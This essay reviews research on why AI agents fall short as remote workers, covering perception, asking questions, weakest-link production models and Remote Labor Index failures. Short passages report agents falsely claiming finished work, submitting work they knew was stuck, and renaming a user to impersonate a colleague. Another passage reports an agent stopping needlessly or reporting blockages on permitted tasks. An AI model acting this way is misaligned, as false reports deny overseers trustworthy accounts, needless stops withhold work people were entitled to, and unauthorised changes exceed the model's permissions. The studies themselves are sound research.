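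There is some evidence that training improves code quality as well as correctness. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how the company gave an existing model, Kimi K3, further reinforcement learning. The resulting model, SWE-2, scored 50.0% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, up from 44.2% for Kimi K3. But the improvement may be narrow. SWE-2 was only 3.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on that version, but almost 19 points behind on FrontierCode 2.0, which has larger tasks and higher standards and on which SWE-2 scored 23.9%.

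Another objection is that agents may seem to lack taste partly because people disagree about quality. Two good editors would cut the same interview differently, and a maintainer of one project might accept code that another would refuse. An agent can't agree with everyone, so it's unfair to count every disagreement as a failure. The Center for AI Safety cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which the automated grader agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

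Disagreement among people does much less to explain the RLI judge's errors. Random differences of opinion could make any judge accept too much, since there's far more bad work to accept by mistake than good work to reject. But such differences would have affected the results for earlier agents too, and the team's cutoff already allowed for them. The judge went wrong when the work changed, which suggests that it had been relying on signs of quality that newer agents could produce without doing good work.

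### Poor taste or poor eyesight

Some apparent lapses of taste are probably failures to see or hear the work. METR reported in its January 2026 note that the tasks AI could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software and research, partly because of poor perception. An agent that samples a few still frames from a video can't tell that a pause lasts too long, however good its sense of timing. The Center found that agents still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, both quick jobs for a skilled person.

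But poor perception can't be the whole explanation, because models also fall short of professional standards on METR's evaluation designs and philosophical arguments, which are text, and on code, which is mostly text. They come closer to those standards on these tasks, though, than on the RLI, where much of the work is visual. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern suggests that an agent that designs rings or edits videos may currently gain more from better perception than from better taste.

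Researchers could test this by having a person describe each piece of work in neutral words, such as the shape of every prong on the ring, and asking the agent whether a client would accept it. If the agent's verdicts matched those of human evaluators, the agent would have good enough taste but inadequate visual perception.

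## The case that agents fail at communication and missing context

An agent with good taste would still disappoint a client if it had misunderstood the job. Some people think misunderstandings like this are what most holds agents back. Much of a job is finding out what people want, who decides, and what has changed, and an agent that never asks may do the wrong task well. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), quotes Andrej Karpathy's complaint that agents "don't ask humans, lack the right context, and try to one-shot everything". It also cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thinks the main obstacle is knowledge that exists only in people's heads. A better memory or a longer context window would not give an agent that knowledge.

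Suppose a podcast guest phones the host and asks to have a story about a former employer cut from the interview. The editor's files don't mention the call. A good editor might notice that the story names a company, ask the host whether the guest is happy with it, and then cut every reference to it. If one reference can't be removed cleanly, the editor tells the host instead of delivering the episode as finished. An agent could fail to notice that information is missing, ask a useful question, use the answer, or report the problem honestly.

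### Why the best-known tests leave communication out

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required human interaction from the RLI, and when a project lacked materials, they asked the freelancer for them. Agents therefore start with a complete brief. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), published by Epoch AI in February, reviews the RLI and two similar tests, OpenAI's GDPval and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law. In all three, an agent receives one fixed prompt and submits one set of results. APEX-Agents at least requires agents to find the relevant files among irrelevant ones, while the other two supply only what the task needs.

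Brand and Burnham concluded that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI could automate whole professions. They would show that people could delegate more tasks, and workers would then spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. But it is also hard to blame poor scores on missing information, because the best agent had a complete brief for every RLI project and still failed most of them.

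### Noticing that something is missing

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of agents working with colleagues. It simulated a software company with 175 tasks and used a language model to play the coworkers. The best agent finished 30.3% of the tasks, and most models struggled with those that involved the company's chat program. One agent asked a coworker whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Those models are now obsolete, and any task that needed the chat program counted as a chat task, so agents could also fail it for reasons other than communication. *WorkWorlds* (2026) adds that, unlike a real company, the simulated one has no history of past operations and no employees with different views of events.

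*Ambig-SWE*, a later study by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), removed information on purpose. It took 500 reports of software problems and gave agents either the full report, a vague summary, or the summary and a simulated user who answered questions using only the full report. When the instructions required it to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports.

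Without such instructions, models almost never asked. When the prompt only allowed questions, Sonnet 4 asked none on 44% of the vague summaries. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, that share fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions on only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder, a leading open-weight model, never asked under any of the prompts. *AmbiBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, found similarly that they could converse politely but seldom noticed when they needed to consult the user.

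People often discover halfway through a task that they are missing information. Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task mentioned "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated person questions as they worked. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had every detail, but only 39.3% when it had to find the gaps itself. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

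Trinh and colleagues conclude that judgment about when to ask is "the binding constraint", but this follows partly from how they chose the tasks. They kept those that top models could usually solve with full information and could almost never solve without it, so few failures could have other causes. An agent also had to close every information gap to pass. Opus 4.6 closed 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. With a 61% chance of closing each gap, an agent would close all of four gaps only about 14% of the time, so even one that asks most of the right questions will usually fail.

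### Asking the right questions

If an agent thinks its guess has a probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong guess wastes an amount of time $L$, and a question takes an amount of time $c$, it should ask when $pL > c$. Suppose an editor told to "make this one punchier" has an even chance of guessing wrong, and a wrong guess means an hour of extra work. A question that takes the host two minutes is then well worth asking, though asking about every cut isn't.

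Trinh and colleagues score both kinds of mistake with

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap and $R$ is the share of gaps it closes. An agent that closes four gaps out of five by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%. Opus 4.6 had the best score on database tasks, 57.5%.

Models seem to have some sense of which questions matter. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. It asked the executive 124 questions, compared with 266 for the user beside it, and still got about two-thirds of the benefit. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all 100 original tasks. It solved 47% after the researchers removed information and 78% when it could ask for the missing details. Poor questions may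 explain part of the remaining gap, because agents often bundled several into one. In a separate comparison, vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out, because a phrase such as "an appropriate color" often led agents to guess confidently, while a complete omission was easier to notice.

Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examines 700 incomplete programming tasks, warns that unnecessary questions can fill an agent's context with irrelevant material. In the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per problem and Sonnet 4 about four, but they got a similar amount of information. Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find. Qwen often asked where a file was and then searched for it anyway.

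Agents' success also depends on what kind of information is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions, but only 12.5% of the time without a stated goal. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as which records were off limits, agents still completed 77.5% of tasks but broke the unstated rule every time, so none counted as a success.

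Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth:

$$\text{estimated success} = \text{average of } (1 - C)J + CF.$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, $J$ is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $F$ is its success rate on the same task with full instructions. Answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a restriction was missing. An agent that doesn't know a rule exists has little reason to ask about it. A new employee might break the same rule, but a careful one would check before opening confidential records.

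How often agents asked questions depended more on the scaffold than on the model. They asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in one scaffold and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Developers can also train models to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for each question about a real gap and penalized it for irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more unfamiliar tasks, and training on database work also improved its questions about programming. Communication therefore looks like one of the easier weaknesses to fix.

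### When an agent asks too much

By November 2026, some models had the opposite problem and stopped too often. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz et al., 2026) simulated six months at a company and scattered 120 tasks through its employees' emails, chats and files. The agent had to work out what each employee still owed other people without being told what to do. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the tasks, more than any other model, but it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked in 41% of the tasks it attempted, and it scored 54.1% overall. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped 7.3% of the time and scored 69.8%.

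Many of these stops were needless. Three tasks required a summary of a list of risks, and GPT-6.1 Sol requested more material in every attempt, while Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine of its attempts at the same tasks. The test exaggerates the harm, because nobody was there to reply and a question usually ended the task. A real manager could have answered in a minute, but having to step in on two tasks out of five would still limit how much of the job they could hand over.

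Agents also have to notice when a request is no longer open. Of the finished requests it listed, Grok 4.7 treated 88% as still waiting for an answer, compared with 9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *SlackBench* (2026) tests a related skill with 140 tasks in which agents piece together answers from chats, documents and code. The best systems scored about 80%, but most of the 33 systems scored below 66%, and many failed to notice when a question rested on a false premise. The best agents can evidently find most of what a company has written down, so the harder part is learning what nobody has written down.

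### Reporting problems honestly

An employer can often rescue a task if the agent admits that it's stuck. Chen and colleagues checked what agents had changed in the company's systems instead of trusting their reports. In 5.3% of attempted tasks across all 17 models, agents claimed to have finished without making any change that counted. GPT-5.4 mini did so 27.5% of the time, and no other model exceeded 14.8%.

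Sometimes an agent recognizes a problem but doesn't tell anyone, and asking better questions wouldn't fix that. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Opus 4.6 noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. In tests by Xu and colleagues, an agent that couldn't find the colleague it needed to question renamed another user to that colleague's name.

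### Whether feedback supplies information or judgment

Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, has published what looks like strong evidence that agents need people to talk to. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 322 simple jobs from the site. Expert freelancers checked the results against lists of requirements and explained what was wrong, and the agents could then retry failed jobs. GPT-5's completion rate rose from 19.6% to 33.5%, a relative gain of 71% but only 14 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 39.8% to 51.2%.

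Yi and colleagues didn't test retries without feedback, so some of the gain may come from having a second chance. With feedback, GPT-5 succeeded on 19% of the failed jobs it retried, which is about its success rate on first attempts. If every job had been equally hard for GPT-5, it would have done as well on a second attempt without feedback. But the failed jobs were presumably harder than average, and agents often fail the same task repeatedly, so the feedback probably helped.

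The experts helped mainly by checking the work carefully, and probably not by supplying missing information. Upwork had screened out jobs that would need substantial follow-up questions, and the experts hadn't seen the original clients' messages, so they knew little more than the agents about what the clients wanted. In the procedure that Yi and colleagues describe, the agent even has the list of requirements from the start. The requirements were objective and quick to verify, such as a word count, so checking them took little taste. The result fits better with the view that agents are bad at checking their own work than with the view that they lack context.

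The experiments by Vijayvargiya, Pu and Trinh and their colleagues isolate the effect of information much better. Their simulated users answered questions about the task but never assessed the agent's work, so any improvement from the answers had to come from information. The AI critic that the Center for AI Safety used on the RLI judged the work but had no information about the client beyond the brief. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of help on the same jobs. Upwork could do so by splitting agents into four groups that get only a second attempt, answers to their questions, an expert's criticism, or both answers and criticism.

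By asking questions, an agent can at best get the information that a complete brief would have contained, so its success rate on projects like those in the RLI would still be around 16% unless it also showed clients drafts and learned from their reactions. Communication is a much more plausible limit in software work, where agents already complete most well-described tasks in these tests and a vague request can turn a likely success into a failure. How much it limits them there depends on how often real requests have gaps that matter, which these experiments can't measure because the researchers created the gaps themselves.

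## The case that the weakest capability sets the limit, whichever it is

Perhaps memory, learning, reliability, judgment and communication can each be the main limit at different times. On this view, work requires several abilities at once, and the weakest one limits what an agent can do until developers improve it and another becomes the weakest. Continual learning could then be the main limit today, as Patel argues, but not next year.

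Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that nobody wants a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat. A podcast host would also reject a well-edited episode that still included a story the guest had asked to remove.

The part of a job that limits an AI agent can be very small. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, a blog post from December 2025, describes researchers who used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The work took two days instead of about 12 working years, and the AI was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or e-mail authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to handle them. An agent with a browser and an e-mail account could now attempt both tasks, so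 something else may limit such reviews today.

### From a simple average to a strict minimum

Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for memory, 0.8 for reliability, 0.9 for communication, 0.4 for continual learning and 0.7 for judgment, where 1 is perfect. Its overall ability as a worker depends on how these scores combine.

If strengths fully make up for weaknesses, the agent's overall score is the average, 0.74. Adding 0.1 to any ability then has the same effect, so developers should improve whichever is easiest.

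The opposite extreme is the minimum rule, which economists call Leontief production:

$$W = \min(c_1, \dots, c_5).$$

Under this rule, extra strength in one capability doesn't make up for the lack of another. The agent scores 0.4, and improving its memory won't raise that score.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a rule in which quality multiplies. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one of its thousands of components, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. If a product requires $n$ tasks, its expected output is

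$$E(y) = k^{\alpha} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB,$$

where $k$ is capital, $\alpha$ measures how much capital matters, and $B$ is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task goes perfectly. The quality $q_i$ is the share of the product's value that survives task $i$ on average. A worker with a quality of 0.95 might ruin one product in 20, or take 5% off the value of every product.

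For the invented agent, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.18. Errors over a long task compound in the same way, except that the numbers multiplied are for successive steps instead of different abilities. An agent with 0.9 for all five abilities would score only 0.59.

Economists often use a more general formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another:

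$$W = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

This is close to the simple average when $\sigma$ is very large and close to the minimum when $\sigma$ is near zero. At $\sigma = 1$ it is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product, which ranks agents in the same order as Kremer's rule. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses $\sigma = 0.3$ to describe how tasks combine in the American economy.

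| Rule | Agent's score now | Learning raised from 0.4 to 0.9 | Judgment raised from 0.7 to 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Constant elasticity, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Fixing learning helps most under every rule, partly because learning has the furthest to rise. It helps 2.5 times as much as fixing judgment under the average and more than four times as much under the product. Under the minimum, fixing judgment achieves nothing. Under the product, making the other four abilities perfect would give an overall score of 0.40, slightly less than raising learning alone to 0.9 would.

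Under the product rule, however, the weakest ability is the best one to work on only if developers can improve it enough. A 10% improvement in any ability has the same effect, so raising continual learning from 0.4 to 0.44 helps as much as raising judgment from 0.7 to 0.77. If developers can raise learning only to 0.44 in a year, the agent will reach 0.20, whereas raising judgment to 0.9 would bring it to 0.23.

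### Why the limit moves

Once learning reaches 0.9, judgment becomes the weakest ability. Raising judgment to 0.9 would then increase the product from 0.41 to 0.52, a gain of 0.12, more than twice the 0.05 it would have added before learning improved. Under the minimum rule, the same improvement in judgment would have added nothing before but would now add 0.1, at which point reliability, at 0.8, becomes the limit.

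People can therefore agree on every score and still disagree about what to fix, if some are thinking about today's agents and others about next year's. Someone who made a real advance in judgment first might also see little change and wrongly conclude that judgment hardly mattered.

One Useful Thing borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole technical system. AI companies concentrate on such problems, so abilities may improve in sudden jumps. For example, models could already summarize a book for a presentation, but they had to draw the slides with code, and the slides looked dull. In late 2025, Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro became good enough to produce whole slides as pictures, and presentations quickly improved.

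If companies do work this way, they will fix easy bottlenecks soon after they find them. The ones that last will mostly be hard to fix, such as continual learning, or hard to notice.

### GPT-5's score under stricter averages

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57% by taking a simple average of its scores on ten abilities. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so the geometric mean and the minimum of the ten scores are both zero.

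In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati looks for something between these extremes. Fourati first raises any score below a tiny floor, $\varepsilon$, to that floor. For the resulting scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, Fourati calculates

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

and then averages the result over a range of values of $p$:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \mathrm{AGI}_p \, dp.$$

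This is the constant-elasticity formula with $p = (\sigma - 1)/\sigma$. It gives the simple average at $p = 1$, the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, at $p = -1$. GPT-5 scores about 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati starts from a simple average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure, but this makes little difference.

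Two of Fourati's choices matter much more. The first is the floor, $\varepsilon$, which replaces a score of zero with one in a million. Without it, GPT-5 would score zero for every $p$ of zero or below. With it, Fourati gets a geometric mean of 16%, but that result depends largely on the size of the floor. With a floor of 1%, the published scores would give about 39%.

The second choice is the range of $p$. When $p$ is negative, which is half the range, a single zero reduces the score to almost nothing. A model with full marks for nine abilities and zero for storage would get about 38%, compared with a simple average of 90%. Even this range is lenient compared with Jones and Tonetti's $\sigma$ of 0.3, which corresponds to a $p$ of about −2.3.

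Fourati also simulates a model that scores 30% on storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. The simple average rises by three points, but Fourati's measure more than doubles, from 24% to about 54% when calculated from the published scores.

The measure therefore depends heavily on the disputed decision by Hendrycks and colleagues to switch off notes and files during the storage tests. If an agent scored even 30% on those tests by using its notes, most of the apparent bottleneck would disappear.

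Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, since a different benchmark would support a different average. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 94% on a mathematics competition that Fourati also lists.

### Tests that combine two abilities

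These formulas assume that weak abilities hold back strong ones, so they aren't evidence that this happens. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea directly, using 100 prompts for each of seven abilities, such as coding, image recognition and tool use, and 100 for each of seven pairs of abilities, such as reading a chart and reasoning about it.

Across 17 models, 38 of 58 scores on tasks that combined two abilities were lower than the model's score on either ability alone. The other 20 fell between the two but closer to the weaker one. A simple average would put every score halfway between. Scores below both abilities fit Kremer's product better than the minimum rule, because multiplying 0.8 by 0.7 gives 0.56, while the minimum is 0.7. But the combined prompts may have been harder than the single-ability ones.

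A second experiment avoids much of this problem. Zhong and colleagues wrote instructions that improved one ability at a time, then repeated the paired tests. Improving the weaker ability raised scores substantially, while changes to the stronger one often made little difference. This suggests that a strong ability often fails to make up for a weak one. However, the models date from 2024 and answered single prompts, so the results provide little evidence about memory or taste over months of work.

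### When strengths cover for weaknesses

Sometimes a strong ability makes up for a weak one. Models that wrote code to draw slides were using their programming skill in place of an ability to design pictures. The slides were dull, but many people could still use them. Agents that keep notes because they have no lasting memory do something similar.

Agents can also make many attempts because software is easy to copy, whereas Kremer assumed that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. If the invented agent has an 18% chance of producing a good episode, ten independent attempts have about an 86% chance of producing at least one. But someone still has to identify the good one, and agents often fail the same task repeatedly, so extra attempts would help less than this calculation suggests.

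The elasticity therefore differs between jobs, and it can change when developers invent a better workaround. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a single constant to describe how human and AI labor combine, but acknowledges that the real pattern is probably much richer and will evolve.

### When people do the weak part

An employer can also give the agent's weak part of the job to a person. Jones and Tonetti model this by letting either a person or a machine do each task. Machines improve faster than people, so the tasks that people still do become the "weak links" that hold back output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

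Spending on computers offers some evidence for this. The share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on them as they became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of how easily capital replaces labor, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, which they treat as an upper limit on $\sigma$. But these figures describe tasks across an economy and don't measure how easily an agent's good memory can make up for poor judgment.

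In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, but growth still doesn't explode until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), thinks such bottlenecks are the main reason economists and AI optimists make different forecasts. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that automation will come much earlier, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it discusses.

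The same logic applies within a single job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, and a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others. Suppose an editor has eight hours to assemble clips and shape the story for an episode, and the quality of each task equals the share of that time spent on it. Splitting the time evenly gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If an agent assembles the clips at a quality of 0.4, the editor can spend all eight hours on the story, which gives 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. The episode is better even though the agent assembles the clips less well than the editor did.

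The editor also becomes harder to replace, because an agent that took over the story would now have to match a quality of 1 instead of 0.5. Gans and Goldfarb show that partial automation can raise workers' incomes for this kind of reason, and that adding up the tasks AI can do will overstate how many workers it displaces.

Dividing a job has drawbacks too. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, argues that doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. An editor who watches all the raw footage while choosing clips also learns what the story could be. If an agent chooses the clips, the editor may have to watch the footage anyway, so automating the first few tasks saves little.

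Handing work back and forth also takes time. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) study jobs made of steps that follow the minimum rule. They find that an employer may do best to give AI a step that people do better. Suppose an agent transcribes an interview, marks the pauses and writes the captions. If a person marked the pauses better, that might save five minutes of later corrections but lose ten minutes in taking over the work and handing it back, so the employer does better to leave all three steps to the agent. In their data, AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighboring ones.

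Kremer's paper suggests that people might be most useful in the last stages of a job. In one version of the model, workers catch mistakes between stages, and the best workers do the last stages because a late mistake ruins more valuable work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared a canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt added the face and hands. An agent could similarly make the rough cut and leave the final cut to a human editor.

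*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes seven ways that AI changes jobs. One is a similar arrangement, in which AI does most of the work while people handle exceptions, check results and supervise. In another, employers roll automation back because quality or reliability has fallen too far. An agent's weakest ability may therefore determine whether it can replace a whole employee, while the share of the job it can take over depends on its stronger abilities. The minimum rule roughly applies to a drop-in remote worker, because its employer hasn't redesigned the job to avoid its weaknesses.

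### Whether these are the right abilities

Which ability is weakest also depends on how finely researchers divide abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 60% for hearing. Fourati shows that this score falls almost to zero if its parts are combined using a geometric mean, because GPT-5 recognized speech perfectly but scored zero for rhythm and musical judgment. If the list of abilities were long enough, almost every person would score zero on at least one. Only abilities that a job needs should count, so rhythm should count for a video editor but not for a translator.

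Abilities that are distinct in people may not be distinct in models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three broad factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling) explained much of the differences in the models' performance. Those models are old, but if abilities still improve together, developers may rarely be able to improve one without improving others.

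One underlying weakness can also cause several apparent ones. Kremer's product assumes that mistakes are independent. But if the invented scores are chances of success and poor vision causes most of the failures, the same projects will tend to fail in several ways at once. The agent could then succeed on as many as 40% of projects instead of 18%.

An overall success rate can't show which ability is weakest. Under the product rule, the best agent's 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index could come from five abilities at about 69% each, and perfecting any one of them would raise the rate only to about 23%. It could also come from four perfect abilities and one at 15.8%, and perfecting that one would make every project succeed.

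## What failed freelance projects reveal about causes

An agent's rejected work may show which ability it lacks better than its success rate does. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a good source of rejected work because its agents attempted jobs that professionals had already done, mostly for paying clients, and evaluators recorded what was wrong with the results.

### How the index works

Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of their past work. They discarded more than half of the 550 projects they collected and added some from elsewhere, for a total of 240. Each project has a brief, the files the professional worked from, and the finished work. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, 3D modeling, graphic design, architecture and audio. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and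 cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were much larger, including one that took 450 hours.

The choice of projects affects what the failures can show. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do much of it, and back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily inspect the results in a web browser. The index therefore contains a lot of work that an agent has to look at or listen to, and much less of the text and code agents do best.

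Three evaluators judge each piece of work, and the majority decides. Each evaluator reads the brief, looks at the professional's work, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work instead. They forgive small flaws if the professional's work has similar ones. In the 2025 tests, evaluators had up to 20 minutes each and took 11.4 minutes on average.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the agents' work was bad, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. Two of the paper's authors also rechecked an agent's work on each of 50 random projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample that small, the true rate of wrongful rejections could still have been as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's automation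 rate at the time.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Scores on the index still seemed stuck the following June. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, quotes Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who works on the index at the data company Scale AI, as saying that agents were "still in this very low region" after six months.

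Less than three weeks later, the record had almost quadrupled. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 16.1%. That score covered only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the testing. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, notes that Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. The Center for AI Safety now gives its score as 15.8%.

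Newer models have since scored higher. Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that runs the human evaluations, lists GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), citing Anthropic's published comparisons, reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026.

| Best agent | Date | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
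|---|---|---:|---:|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | June 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | By early November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The best agent went from 6 acceptable projects to 99 in about a year, though it still failed the other 141. Hinchcliffe points out that the record has doubled roughly every three months, but that this can't continue because the score has a ceiling. Two more doublings would take it past 100%.

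Part of the rise came from giving agents more resources. In 2025, computing cost an average of $2.34 per project, and agents that used a graphical desktop had an hour by default. The July 2026 agents had far more time and money, an AI critic, and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. But Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly the same setup as Fable 5 and did only about half as well. Fable 5's larger budget mostly covered its higher price, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the model itself.

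### Four kinds of fault

To find out why agents failed, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written comments from about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. They found that 45.6% of the work was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% was inconsistent across files.

These figures add up to 113.7%, so some work was labelled with more than one fault. The paper doesn't report which faults occurred together. If every piece of work had at least one label, as the paper's description implies, at most 13.7% had two or more.

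That is hard to reconcile with Scale AI's announcement, which says that failed projects often had several faults at once. In its example, an agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring. The agent ignored the picture and submitted two newly generated images, which looked amateurish and showed two different rings.

The mismatch probably arose because the instructions let evaluators stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. An evaluator who opens an empty folder can't judge the quality of the missing design. The labels therefore tend to record the first serious fault and miss others behind it, so the 45.6% for poor quality is probably too low. For the same reason, fixing the labeled fault wouldn't always have produced work that a client would accept.

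There doesn't seem to be a newer breakdown of failures. The public ranking, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists Fable 5 but still gives the failure figures from 2025. Those figures describe agents that completed at most six of 240 projects, so they may not accurately describe the failures of agents that complete 99.

A few published examples suggest how the failures have changed. In what appears to be the same ring project, Fable 5 built a 3D model with the right stone, and the Center for AI Safety objected only to the shape of the prongs. Another client wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voice-over. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed a project with almost the same brief in 2025. In 2026 the newer models' animations were smoother and matched the voice-over better, but the Center still didn't accept Fable 5's version as finished work. If these cases are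 typical, agents now make fewer crude mistakes, such as leaving out files, and a larger share of their failures come from poor quality.

### What could have caused each fault

The four labels describe what a client would notice, and very different weaknesses can produce the same fault. Here is how three explanations would account for five real cases:

| Case | Poor reliability | Poor judgment | Poor senses or software skills |
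|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-second video instead of 8 minutes | Never checked the length | Thought a sample would do | Had a tool that made only short clips |
| An empty or unreadable file | Never opened it | Unlikely | Couldn't export it properly |
| A house that changes between views | Lost track of the design | Thought the changes didn't matter | Couldn't build one 3D model, or couldn't see the changes |
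| A childlike drawing made of basic shapes | Skipped the final review | Thought it was good enough | Couldn't draw anything better |
| A generated picture passed off as a 3D render | Forgot what the brief required | Thought only appearance mattered | Couldn't operate the 3D program |

Some of these cases offer enough evidence to favor one explanation. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave agents Google's Veo 3 for making video. It produces clips of up to eight seconds, so an agent that delivered eight seconds of video had probably handed in a single clip. An 8-minute video would have required at least 60 clips in a matching style, or a different method such as animation written in code. A more careful agent would have noticed that the video was too short, but would still have needed a way to make the rest.

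The choice of tool probably also explains why the house changes between views. Inconsistencies were especially common when agents used AI generators, according to the paper. An image generator draws each view of a house from scratch, so the windows may move between the front view and the side view. An architect makes one 3D model and takes every view from it, so the views match. To do the same, the agent needs to be able to use a 3D program. A better memory wouldn't help much, because an image generator can vary the details even when given a full written description of the house.

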